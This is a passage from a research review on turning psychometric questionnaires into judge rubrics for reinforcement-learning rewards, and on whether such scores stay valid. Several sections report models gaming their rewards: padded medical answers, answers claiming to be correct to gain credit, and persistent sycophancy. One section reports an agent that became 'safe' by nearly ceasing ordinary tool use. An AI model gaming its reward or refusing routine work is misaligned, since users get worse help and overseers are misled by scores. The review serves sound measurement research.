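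*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar decomposition, in which the judge's score is the true reward plus a bias plus random noise. It defines reward hacking as what happens when training raises the bias while the true reward stalls or falls. In the sum above, T lags behind but never falls. The text gets worse only if the irrelevant feature, N, also damages the construct. If each unit of N removes more than a quarter of a unit of the construct, and the judge misses the damage, the construct ends lower than it began while the score rises.

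### Medical answers that score higher and get worse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) is the classic study of this problem. According to the summary in *RubricArmor* (2026), it found that optimising a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowered the score from a second, "gold" reward model. Experiments from 2026 suggest that rubrics help with this problem less than hoped.

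*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with a weighted sum of rubric lines as the reward. The model's score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate lines, written by practising doctors and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' lines for that case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

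The explanation is that a summed score can give the same credit for a correct decision about urgency as for a reminder to drink water, although the reminder is much easier to produce. Before training, the researchers checked this by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

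The length of the trained answers seems to explain little of the decline. They were four times as long, but cutting them by 42 per cent left the score on the doctors' lines almost unchanged, at 27.1. Changing how the rubric's lines were combined, without changing their wording, had a larger effect. Giving credit for a group of lines only if the answer satisfied all of them brought the score to 34.9, and asking the judge for one overall mark brought it to 36.7. Both scores are still well below the untrained model's 54.1, so adding up the lines explains only part of the decline.

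The decline isn't inevitable either. Models trained the same way on writing tasks improved on held-out measures, and two judges who saw no rubric preferred them almost every time. The researchers don't know why writing was different.

A bad result like the medical one could come from the judge or from the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by comparing the training judge with a panel of three stronger models. The weaker training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9 per cent of medical rubric lines when both marked the untrained model's answers, a rate that a developer might well have accepted as validation.

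During training, the share of lines newly marked as satisfied by the judge since the previous check that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent. The training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The stronger judge therefore fixed much of the problem, but it cost more per answer.

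Using a stronger judge didn't fix the rubric. When the panel of three models compared answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Messick would call this construct underrepresentation, because the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good. The omission might do little damage on texts that weren't optimized for the rubric, if answers that cover more points also tend to be accurate, but training can raise coverage without raising accuracy.

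*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes checking for judge error by having a stronger judge from another model family rescore the outputs every 20 training steps. This wouldn't reveal what the rubric leaves out, because both judges apply the same rubric.

These results are strong evidence of a disagreement between models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel's marks on individual rubric lines against those of human experts, but no humans compared the trained and untrained answers overall. They also did only one training run per condition. The medical study did three, and the same decline appeared in all of them.

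### Small gains, ceilings and drift

Some training runs go reasonably well. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 80 per cent of a set of 402 prompts with expert-written rubrics. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the last two. The decline looks more like unstable training than the Goodhart pattern, in which the score keeps rising while quality falls.

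On 81 other prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the answers became a third shorter, so the gain didn't come from padding. However, 0.795 was the highest score among ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model). Taking the highest inflates the figure, as picking the best of 16 drafts does, because part of the top score's lead is luck. When a second judge marked new answers, the gain was 0.023 and not statistically significant. No people rated the answers.

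Training can also leave a rubric unable to distinguish between answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a run in which, for 41.2 per cent of prompts, all eight sampled answers eventually received full credit. Some answers had also gained credit by claiming to be correct, and the average score fell when a judge regraded them with instructions to ignore such claims.

The correlation with the construct weakens well before that point. If training shrinks the spread of the scores to a fraction u of what it was, and the relation between score and construct otherwise stays the same, the new correlation is

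r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For r = .75 and u = 0.5, r′ is .49. Validation figures from before training therefore overstate how well the rubric distinguishes among the trained model's texts, even without any gaming of the rubric.

Shan and Shao propose a measure of how far the meaning of a rubric line drifts during training. The judge scores a fixed set of texts at the start and again later, and the measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of scores. This would detect a judge that changes during training. If the judge stays the same, its scores for the fixed texts vary only randomly, so the measure stays close to zero even while the model learns to exploit the rubric. Detecting that exploitation requires looking at the scores for the new texts the model writes during training.

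### Signs of an attribute and parts of it

Even an accurate judge and a complete rubric would leave a conceptual problem. Most attitude scales are reflective, meaning that the construct causes the indicators. People who dislike the other party rate it coldly, avoid its supporters and perhaps insult them online. Changing one of these indicators by some other means, such as paying a partisan to write friendly posts about the other party, doesn't change the attitude.

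In a formative measure, such as Borsboom's index of socio-economic status, the indicators make up the construct, so a higher salary raises a person's status by definition.

Training acts directly on the indicators in the rubric. If the rubric is formative, the developer wants this, as long as the judge scores each indicator correctly and the list of indicators is complete. If the rubric is reflective, training produces the indicators without the construct that used to cause them, so they are no longer evidence of it.

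Whether a rubric is reflective or formative depends on whether changing an indicator alone would change the attribute. For the eight-attitude rubric, that depends on what the score is supposed to describe. If it describes the writer's attitude, the rubric is reflective, and the lack of insults in a trained model's text is no evidence of any attitude behind it. If it describes how hostile the text is, the rubric is mostly formative, because name-calling is part of the hostility and removing it makes the text less hostile. Even then, the rubric should exclude exclamation marks and include polite contempt. If the score describes readers' feelings, the rubric's items are assumed to cause those feelings, and only an experiment on readers can test that assumption.

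Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) give an example close to the formative end in *RUBAS*. They trained models that use software tools, rewarding behaviour such as calling the required tool and not passing it unsafe inputs. Ordinary code checked every rubric item except whether the model had refused. An agent that no longer passes unsafe inputs to its tools is safer in that respect, whatever the reason. The gains carried over to four outside safety tests, where Qwen3-8B's average risk score fell from 52.7 to 15.9 per cent. Its score on ordinary tool use fell from 83.7 to 79.5.

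Formative rubrics can still go wrong by leaving things out. Loye and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B with a different method, using pairs of answers ranked by their reward. Its average risk score fell from 54.8 to 11.8, lower than with their main method, but its score on ordinary tool use fell from 85.3 to 0.2. The model rarely did anything dangerous because it had practically stopped working. They sensibly count this as a failed run.

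An animosity rubric could fail in the same way, because every item penalises something. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and the trained models wrote more. A rubric that only penalises faults should have the opposite effect. Under Jia and colleagues' rules, a dry post about road repairs gets the best possible total, so a model trained on that reward alone could do well by avoiding politics. The developer would need a second reward for discussing the subject the model was asked about.

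### Models trained on counselling scales

No published study appears to have trained a model on a rubric converted from an attitude questionnaire. The closest examples come from psychotherapy, where researchers have used two established scales.

The Working Alliance Inventory measures how far a client and therapist agree on goals and tasks, and how strong their bond is. *Conversational Topic Recommendation in Counseling and Psychotherapy with Decision Transformer* (2024) uses it to reward a system that suggests what a counsellor should talk about next. The reward is the similarity between the inventory's items and segments of the dialogue. A conversation could therefore score highly because its wording resembled the questionnaire's, whether or not the client trusted the counsellor.

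*Interactive Agents* (2024) shows that such scores can diverge from the construct even without training. A language model rated real counselling sessions and sessions in which two language models played counsellor and client. The simulated sessions scored higher on all three parts of the inventory, including the bond (5.95 against 5.81), even though they had no human client to form one. Their transcripts contained indicators of a bond because language models can write them.

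The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale is a better candidate for conversion because it has always used trained observers rather than self-report. They score a therapist's session from 0 to 6 on 11 skills, such as setting an agenda and giving homework, so a judge that reads transcripts replaces the observer and still rates a session. Some of the skills are also arguably formative, since setting an agenda is part of doing this kind of therapy properly.

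In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B against the rubric. The model held ten-turn conversations with simulated patients, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored each conversation. The reward was the sum of the scores for nine of the eleven skills, minus penalties for unsafe behaviour, such as failing to respond to a crisis. They dropped the other two because human raters agreed too little about them.

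Two licensed practitioners then rated 20 conversations from the model before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their average score rose from 0.15 to 0.57, close to the judge's rise from 0.16 to 0.59. On the original scale, where 3 means satisfactory, their average rose from about 0.9 to 3.4. The rate of safety violations they found fell from 0.38 to 0.20.

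This is the best human evidence for any model trained on a clinical scale. Therapy jargon and extra length don't explain the gains, since adding either to a conversation didn't raise the judge's scores. Outside clinicians also rated the trained model higher, and it improved on the two skills that were not in the reward, so training evidently didn't just exploit quirks of one judge.

But the practitioners were applying the same scale, so their agreement can't show whether the scale still measures good therapy after a model has trained on it. The judge gave 110 real counselling sessions that others had labelled high quality an average of 0.41, well below the trained model's 0.59. The comparison is loose because the counsellors were talking to real people and weren't training for this scale, but it suggests that either a small model outperforms good counsellors or the score favours technique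 that is easy to see in a transcript. Clinicians could help decide which by comparing the conversations without the scale. The most important outcome is whether patients improve, which can't be measured with simulated patients.

The scale can also hit a ceiling. In *Psy-Chronicle* (2026), GPT-4o rated 100 machine-written counselling sessions and gave an average of 5.6 out of 6 on six general skills, including understanding and collaboration. Scores that high barely distinguish the sessions, so they would give a training procedure almost no signal. Agenda, feedback and homework, which concern session structure, averaged between 3.5 and 4.

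### Models trained to be empathetic

Empathy rewards usually come from a psychological theory instead of a questionnaire's items. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, started from the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard's account of empathy as a cycle. The supporter grasps what the other person feels and expresses that understanding, and the other person takes it in. A judge scores each stage, and the reward is the harmonic mean of the three scores:

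reward = 3 / (1/understanding + 1/expression + 1/reception)

The harmonic mean of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 is about 0.25, while the ordinary average is 0.63. A warm style therefore can't make up for a reply that leaves the other person feeling unheard. A separate penalty covers flattery and repetition. In a blinded study, more than 70 per cent of users preferred the trained model's replies, which is evidence that the training did something people like.

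Other results depend heavily on the design of the reward. The simpler of two empathy rewards in *Echo-N1* (2025) soon reached its maximum, after which the model got worse on held-out examples. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 15 annotators with backgrounds related to psychology chose between replies from three empathy-trained models. Of their choices, 51.5 per cent went to the model whose reward adapted during the conversation, and about 24 per cent to each of the others. This shows which reward worked best, but not how much any of them helped, because the comparison included no untrained model.

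Preference is also an imperfect check on empathy, because users may enjoy a sycophantic reply, which tells them what they want to hear, as much as an understanding one. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) repeats Wang and colleagues' method with a different judge and finds that training improved empathy but did not correct sycophancy. Raters would have to score empathy and sycophancy separately, ideally on conversations in which the user is wrong and an empathetic reply has to disagree.

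## Whether the original questionnaire can test the trained model

After training a model on a converted rubric, a developer can give it the original questionnaire, which seems like an easy way to check whether the attitude took hold. Suppose the model rates the other party at 45 on the feeling thermometer before training on an animosity rubric and at 70 afterwards. Among people, a rise of 25 degrees would be a very large effect.

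A model's thermometer rating could mean very little. The thermometer measures feelings toward "the other party", but a model belongs to no party, so the developer has to assign it one. The model's answer is also a short text about political opponents, and the training was designed to make such texts friendlier. The rating could rise while the model's posts about a budget dispute stay just as hostile.

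### What the answers would have to show

The model's ratings count as evidence only if they stay much the same when the developer rewords the question or reverses the answer options. They must also predict what the model writes when nobody asks about its attitudes, so versions that give warmer ratings should write less hostile posts. This relation must still hold after training, because training can change either the ratings or the posts without changing the other. Comparing ratings from before and after training also assumes measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in both versions of the model.

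Nobody appears to have used the original questionnaire to test a model trained with a rubric converted from an attitude scale. *More Than Just Style* (2026) took a similar first step. It trained models towards either "Feeling" or "Thinking", two opposed preferences from Myers-Briggs personality typing, and then gave them a questionnaire. One model chose the Feeling answer 63.0 per cent of the time before training, 82.6 per cent after training towards Feeling, and 39.1 per cent after training towards Thinking. Prompts alone moved the same model to 93.5 and 8.7 per cent. Because prompts can shift the answers further than training does, a large shift doesn't show that training changed anything deep. The paper used the questionnaire only to confirm that the answers had moved as intended, and tested behaviour separately.

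Training can also teach the model how to answer the questionnaire. In one condition, *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) deliberately added about half of a personality questionnaire, with suitable answers, to the training prompts. A converted rubric may do something similar by accident, because it rewards texts that fit the questionnaire's definitions.

### Items that give away what they measure

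In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) profiled eight open models in two ways. The first used long and short versions of established questionnaires on Schwartz's values and the Big Five traits. The second used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. People had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking, and a reply received a label such as "agreeableness" if people with more of that trait tended to rate it as closer.

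The second profile uses the probability that a model assigns to each reply. For a value or trait c,

score(c) = average over requests of [average log-probability of the replies labelled c]

Song and colleagues then checked whether the two profiles ranked the values and traits in the same order:

| Average rank correlation | Values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.77 |
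| Long questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

A rank correlation over five traits is very noisy, and the correlations for individual models on the long Big Five questionnaire ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. But the gap between the first row and the others is statistically significant, and it remained after the researchers controlled for reply length.

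They suspected that the questionnaires' wording explained the models' consistent answers. An item about having a forgiving nature is obviously about agreeableness, so a model can give it the same approving answer as every other item on agreeableness. To test this, they showed models an item and the definition of a construct, and asked whether the item measured that construct. They scored the answers with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the model's yeses that were right and the share of true matches it found. The average F1 was between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires, but only 0.09 on the requests and replies.

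They also rewrote 84 items to make the construct less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the Big Five questionnaire, the intended trait explained 49 per cent of the variation in answers before the rewrite and 24 per cent after it. On the values questionnaire, the share fell from 53 to 43 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Recognisable wording evidently accounts for much of the consistency in answers to the Big Five questionnaire, and perhaps for some of it in answers to the values questionnaire.

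The most relevant result for a before-and-after check compares four base models with versions of them trained to follow instructions. Training raised questionnaire scores for socially approved values in 11 of 12 comparisons, but raised the matching scores from the models' replies in only seven. Across all ten values, the two sets of changes were almost unrelated (average cosine −0.10, where 1 would mean the same pattern of change). This evidence is indirect, because instruction training doesn't target one particular value as an animosity rubric would, but it shows that training can change questionnaire answers and replies in different ways.

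Assigning the model a party may not help either. When Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, a young or right-wing person, the questionnaire answers mostly shifted towards those of real people in that group, but the probabilities of the replies showed no such pattern.

One of the comparisons between the models and people is less even than it looks. People's questionnaire profiles did predict which replies they identified with, but both measures were self-reports, whereas the second measure for the models was a probability. Asking the models how close each reply was to their own thinking would have been a fairer match, though it would have revealed less about what they write.

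### Sexism, racism and behaviour in tasks

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values. They compared the answers with what the models did in a related task:

| Questionnaire | Task | What counted as more of the construct |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Writing reference letters for men and women | More gender-stereotyped wording |
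| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommending neighbourhoods to white and Black users | Better-off neighbourhoods for white users |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advising on everyday dilemmas | Advice that upholds the moral value in question |

When the researchers reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as 144 people who answered both versions. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency far more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire after the reversal. On the racism questionnaire, the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, kept every answer when the prompt's final punctuation changed and none when the options were reversed. It was probably picking a position in the list regardless of the question. A developer who had tested only the punctuation change would have judged it perfectly reliable.

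The questionnaires correlated roughly as they do in people. Sexism and racism correlated at 0.47, respect for authority and benevolent sexism (the belief that women are pure and need men's protection) at 0.43, and fairness and hostile sexism at −0.37. Jung and colleagues count this as convergent validity, but with 17 models, even the largest of these correlations has a 95 per cent interval of about −0.01 to 0.78. Models could also produce this pattern by giving approved answers to every sensitive question, some more consistently than others.

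The questionnaires did not predict how the models behaved on the tasks. All the correlations between answers and behaviour were negative or weakly positive. For racism, larger models within a family tended to give less racist answers but more unequal recommendations. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap in neighbourhood quality in favour of white users was 0.86 in the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.83 and 2.66 in the next two sizes, and 3.21 in the 72-billion-parameter model.

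Model size may explain part of the negative relation. A larger model has probably learned more about which neighbourhoods are well off and had more training in giving acceptable answers to questions about race. A developer comparing one model before and after training holds size constant, so they might not see the relation. But someone using the questionnaire to choose between models would tend to pick ones that treat Black users worse.

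The evidence on sexism is weaker because the task measures it poorly. The list of "communal" words, which the researchers treat as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". English uses "her" as the feminine of both "him" and "his", so a letter about Kelly can score as more communal than an otherwise identical letter about Joseph. The models' average scores also ranged only from 1.42 to 1.75, which left little variation for the questionnaire to predict.

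### Models standing in for employees

Some researchers use models as substitutes for survey respondents, and the answers then have to meet a stricter standard than those of a single trained model. Average answers can't show whether the substitution works. Suppose three people answer two items with 1 and 5, 3 and 3, and 5 and 1, while a model playing those people answers 1 and 1, 3 and 3, and 5 and 5. Each item has the same average and spread for the people and the model, but the correlation between the items is −1 for the people and 1 for the model.

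Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, looked for errors of this kind in 37 models. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about organisational change, engagement with their work, and performance. Each model received the profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, role and sector, and answered as each one. The averages were off as well, with the models' answers about half a point lower, but the relations between answers show more about why the data look plausible:

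| | Employees | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of one respondent's answers (standard deviation) | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Pairs of subscales too similar to count as distinct | 33% | 67% |
| Effect of attitudes on performance through engagement | 0.16 | 0.42 (median) |
| Variance in real employees' performance explained | 28% | Below zero on average |

The last row reports a practical test, in which the researchers fitted equations to data from either real or simulated employees to predict performance from attitudes and engagement, then applied them to real employees they had held back. Equations fitted to simulated data did worse, on average, than guessing the mean for everyone, although those from four of the 37 models did as well as the equation fitted to real data.

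The models usually got the direction of a relation right but overstated its strength. They also produced relations that the employees didn't show. Of seven indirect effects that were indistinguishable from zero in the human data, four were significant when the researchers pooled the models' answers.

When models played employees, their answers had a higher Cronbach's alpha than the real employees' answers in 79 per cent of comparisons. Playing an employee is a different task from answering for oneself, but the result is a reason to be cautious about internal consistency in a model's answers. Animosity and support for violence move separately in people, so tolerant answers from a trained model on all eight attitudes in Voelkel and colleagues' survey would be a reason for suspicion, though a developer might take them as a sign of a firm democratic outlook.

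### When the answers did predict behaviour

Questionnaires have sometimes predicted what models do. The clearest cases come from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). The researchers thought earlier questionnaires might have failed because they measured the Big Five traits, which are broad and predict specific acts poorly even in people. They therefore also wrote items based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intention to do a particular thing in a particular situation predicts whether they do it. For example, they asked the model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game it was about to play, whereas a Big Five item might be about whether it is cautious in general.

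They tested 11 models under varied settings and correlated answers with behaviour within each model. They ran one version with the questions and the task in the same conversation, and another with them in separate conversations.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence in factual answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
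| Avoiding stereotypes in word associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The average for the first three behaviours in one conversation was 0.40, similar to what studies of people find. The Big Five items predicted none of the four behaviours, even in the same conversation.

Sycophancy shows why separate conversations matter. The models' answers about it were fairly consistent across the two versions (0.59), but their behaviour wasn't (−0.02). The questions had apparently influenced the behaviour that followed them, so the correlation of 0.47 reflected the conversation's content rather than a lasting tendency. The honesty results are the best evidence that a questionnaire can measure something more stable. But across all four tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive relation between answers and behaviour in separate conversations. The negative figures for stereotypes mean that the stronger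 a model's stated intention to avoid them, the more stereotyped its associations were.

Questionnaire answers and behaviour can also be linked because the same instruction shaped both. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used 2,250 prompts to give models different personalities, then compared their questionnaire scores with the personality that software detected in status updates they wrote. The prompts shifted the updates in the expected direction, according to the review of earlier work in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. But a status update written in character is close to a questionnaire answer, since both show what sort of person is supposedly writing. In *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), telling models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness but hardly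 changed their sycophancy.

A questionnaire would be most likely to work as a test of a model trained on an animosity rubric if it asked about a specific act, such as insulting Republicans in a post about the budget, and if the developer collected the posts in separate conversations. But the developer could then ask people to rate those posts without using the questionnaire.

### The same models as respondents and as judges

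None of this shows that models are bad judges. A model that recognises what a questionnaire item measures can give the approved answer regardless of what it writes elsewhere, which undermines the questionnaire. A model acting as a judge has to recognise the construct to apply the rubric, and it has the text in front of it.

The 25-model study lets us compare the two roles directly. Its researcher wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests, and kept 100 that formed five consistent scales (alpha of at least 0.93). The models answered the questionnaire and also replied to ordinary prompts. People rated a sample of the replies. Three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each rated all the replies except those from its own developer's models. All three judges were among the 25 models studied.

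| Trait | Questionnaire and human ratings | Judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Claude Opus 4.6's questionnaire answers put it almost two standard deviations below the average model on guardedness, but people rated its replies as slightly more guarded than average. Yet the panel of judges that included it agreed with people more on guardedness than on any other trait. With only 25 models, each correlation is imprecise, but the difference between the average correlations is large. The judges' correlation of 0.51 is also stronger than it looks, because noise in the human ratings limited any correlation with them to about 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait.

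Song and colleagues' F1 of 0.09 is weak evidence against judges, even though a judge also has to find constructs in ordinary text. Their labels record which people identified with a reply, not what the reply expresses. Agreeable people may favour advice that shows no sign of agreeableness, and a careful human reader might miss the link too. GPT-4o did well on most of Schwartz's values in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' study, which compared its judgements with readers' own labels.

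Some faults could still affect both roles. A judge that chooses from a list of scores may favour a certain position in the list, so a developer should try the rubric with the scores in reverse order too. Subscales also merge in simulated employees, which resembles the halo effect in judges.

On responsiveness, the judges may have shared a bias with the models they rated. The models' questionnaire answers correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings, and differences in length and formatting didn't explain the gap. This is one result from 25 models and could be due to chance. If it replicates, a trained model's questionnaire answers and the judge's scores could improve together while human readers notice no difference in its posts.

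## How to validate a converted rubric for a stated use

Validity evidence for the original questionnaire doesn't apply to a trained model, so a developer has to collect evidence about the rubric's own scores. How much evidence they need depends on what the rubric keeps from the original scale. Researchers disagree on this, though few argue the point openly.

### What a rubric owes to its scale

Keeping a scale's definitions isn't enough for a rubric to inherit the scale's standing, because a clear prompt can still produce scores that track something else. Jia and colleagues lean on the idea that it is enough, without quite stating it, when they argue that survey measures and codebooks are easy to translate into prompts because they have long had to be precise to be reliable. That precision is a good reason to expect a clear prompt. They evidently saw that the scores also needed checking,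 because they compared GPT-4 with coders and tested the feeds on people.

Conversion can also lose some of a scale's content. In *Why Are We Lonely?*, Kim, Paek and colleagues (2026) converted the UCLA Loneliness Scale into a rubric for scoring Reddit posts. Respondents to the original scale rate how often each of 20 first-person statements describes how they feel. Three professors of nursing dropped 5 of these items because they found them too hard for an outside observer to judge.

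Simons, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *From traces to measures*, treat a converted scale as a new instrument. They recommend using the original items as a pool of prompts and then testing the scores from scratch. They tried this with 19 items on how certain, important and moral people's attitudes are, rewording each to be about a text's author. GPT-3.5, now an old model, applied the items to 4,063 tweets. After the team dropped items that grouped badly, the three sets of scores had reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.97.

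Simons and colleagues then tested whether tweets that take a stance score higher than tweets that don't, as they should if people who take a public stance hold stronger attitudes. Tweets in favour of the topic did score higher, even after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative the wording was. Tweets against it scored lower than neutral ones, and the difference was significant on importance. The scores may reflect something like warmth towards the topic. Simons and colleagues allow that opposition might be a poor test of attitude strength, but in either case the original scales' track record did not reveal the problem. Watson and colleagues fairly criticise the study for not checking the scores against established scales, although nobody had questionnaire answers from the people who wrote the tweets.

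The remaining view is that a rubric only needs to produce the intended effect. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, comes closest to this view. It proposes asking users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation and training on their answers, but it doesn't fully fit the view because it requires that someone has validated those answers.

This view is defensible for a fixed feed, as long as the platform claims nothing more than the effect. It fails in training because an experiment on users covers only one version of a model, and every update produces a new version. Developers can't practically run an experiment on each one, so between experiments they have to rely on the score as a proxy for the effect, which is a claim about what the score measures.

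So a rubric used as a reward is a new instrument, and the scale supplies only a definition and some predictions to test.

### A loneliness score as a reward

Suppose a company wants its chat assistant to make users less lonely and starts from Kim and colleagues' rubric. The judge marks each of 15 lines "yes" (1), "no" (−1) or "not judgeable" (0), so totals run from −15 to 15. Every four weeks, the app asks each user the same question, "How have things been with the people in your life?", and the judge scores the answer. The assistant's reward is the fall in the user's score since the previous answer.

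No published standard sets the thresholds below. They are judgement calls based on earlier studies and on ordinary sampling error.

| Step | Evidence to collect | The project stops if |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and use | A written claim naming the users, texts and outcome | An easy way to raise the reward doesn't help users, and no rule blocks it |
| Map the content | Votes from 10 experts on each line | The lines that 9 of 10 call essential leave out part of the definition |
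| Check the judge's reasons | 200 "yes" marks with quoted evidence | Deleting the evidence changes fewer than half the marks |
| Test structure | Answers from 1,500 users | The lines share nothing beyond length and low mood |
| Test convergence and discrimination | Two rounds of questionnaires from 700 users | The score correlates below 0.30 with the scale, or no better with it than with depression |
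| Test groups | 100 people per group | Recently bereaved people score no higher than people who live alone contentedly |
| Test effects on users | 700 users per group | Scores and questionnaires favour different assistants |
| Repeat after training | 700 new users, then 1,600 per group | The score improves but the questionnaire barely does |

### From a claim to a fixed rubric

The company might claim that, among adults who use the assistant every week, a fall in the score over four weeks means the user has become less lonely, and that training the assistant to produce such falls makes users less lonely. But the score can also fall because the user says less. A user whose first answer gets seven yeses and eight "not judgeable" marks scores 7. If the same user later writes "Fine, thanks," every line is marked "not judgeable" and the score is 0. The assistant earns 7 points for that fall, so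 it could earn points by making people reluctant to talk. The company can prevent this by counting only the lines that the judge marked yes or no both times.

Anyone validating a converted rubric should also consider whether the stated use requires one. If most users would answer a few questions from the scale, their answers would be better evidence than a judge's reading of a paragraph.

For the expert review, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, borrow the content validity ratio that C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975:

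CVR = (experts who call the line essential − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the size of the panel. Nine votes out of ten give a CVR of 0.8. If the experts were tossing coins, nine or more would agree about 1 per cent of the time, and eight or more 5.5 per cent of the time, so nine is a sensible minimum. In a panel of five, only a unanimous vote is convincing, since four or more would agree by chance 19 per cent of the time. Aich and colleagues use panels of five, and GPT-5.5 plays all five experts. One model in five roles can make the same mistake five times, so the company should recruit people.

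A second panel should see only the finished rubric lines and say what each one seems to measure. If several panelists answer "sadness" or "living alone" for a line from a loneliness scale, that line no longer measures what the scale does. Dropping some lines is acceptable, but loneliness covers both having too few relationships and having none that are close. If every line about closeness is dropped, the remaining lines measure social contact.

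Weights need the same scrutiny. In 10 of the 48 expert-written rubrics that Aich and colleagues could score, the heavier weights tended to go to requirements that their panel rated as less essential. GPT-5.5 simulated that panel, so the model may have been wrong rather than the experts. Equal weights are a reasonable default unless the human panel gives a reason to change them.

The company should then freeze the wording and the answer format. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tested five models on three scoring tasks and found that changing only the format, range or sign of the rating scale moved roughly 20 per cent of texts into a different category. Switching from "yes" and "no" to numbers halfway through would make the earlier results hard to use.

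### Testing the judge's scores

Kim and colleagues' prompt requires the judge to identify explicit evidence in the text. Reading this evidence is a quick way to find gross errors, such as a "yes" given because the user lives alone, but it doesn't show how the judge reached its mark. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews experiments in which models relied on a hint and then left it out of their stated reasoning. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that studies of judges' explanations mostly check for coherence or stability, which amounts to face validity.

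A better test is to delete the quoted evidence and rescore the answer. If the judge gave a "yes" because of "I eat alone every night and hate it," the mark should change when that sentence is deleted. Some marks will stay the same because people repeat themselves, so requiring half of them to change is a lenient threshold. Deleting an unrelated sentence of similar length from the same answers shows how often marks change anyway. With 200 marks, the margin of error on the share that change is at most 7 percentage points.

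To test the rubric's structure, Simons and colleagues suggest splitting the texts into three parts: one for exploring which lines group together, one for checking the consistency of those groups, and one for correlations with outside measures. This prevents a developer from choosing lines and testing them on the same data. With 500 users in each part, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.045. The analysis should compare users rather than single sentences, because the claim is about users.

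Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives a reason to be cautious about treating a single strong factor as success. Kearns analysed the results of 4,395 language models on 19 reasoning tasks. Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which earlier researchers had taken for general ability. When Kearns included model size in the analysis, the factor mostly reflected size. The length of a user's answer could have the same effect here, because a long answer gives the judge more lines to mark. The company should include length and general low mood in its analysis and check what the lines still have in common.

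The reward also needs more reliability than a single score does, because it is a difference between two scores. If both scores have reliability r and correlate with each other at c, and their spread is equal, the difference has reliability

(r − c) / (1 − c)

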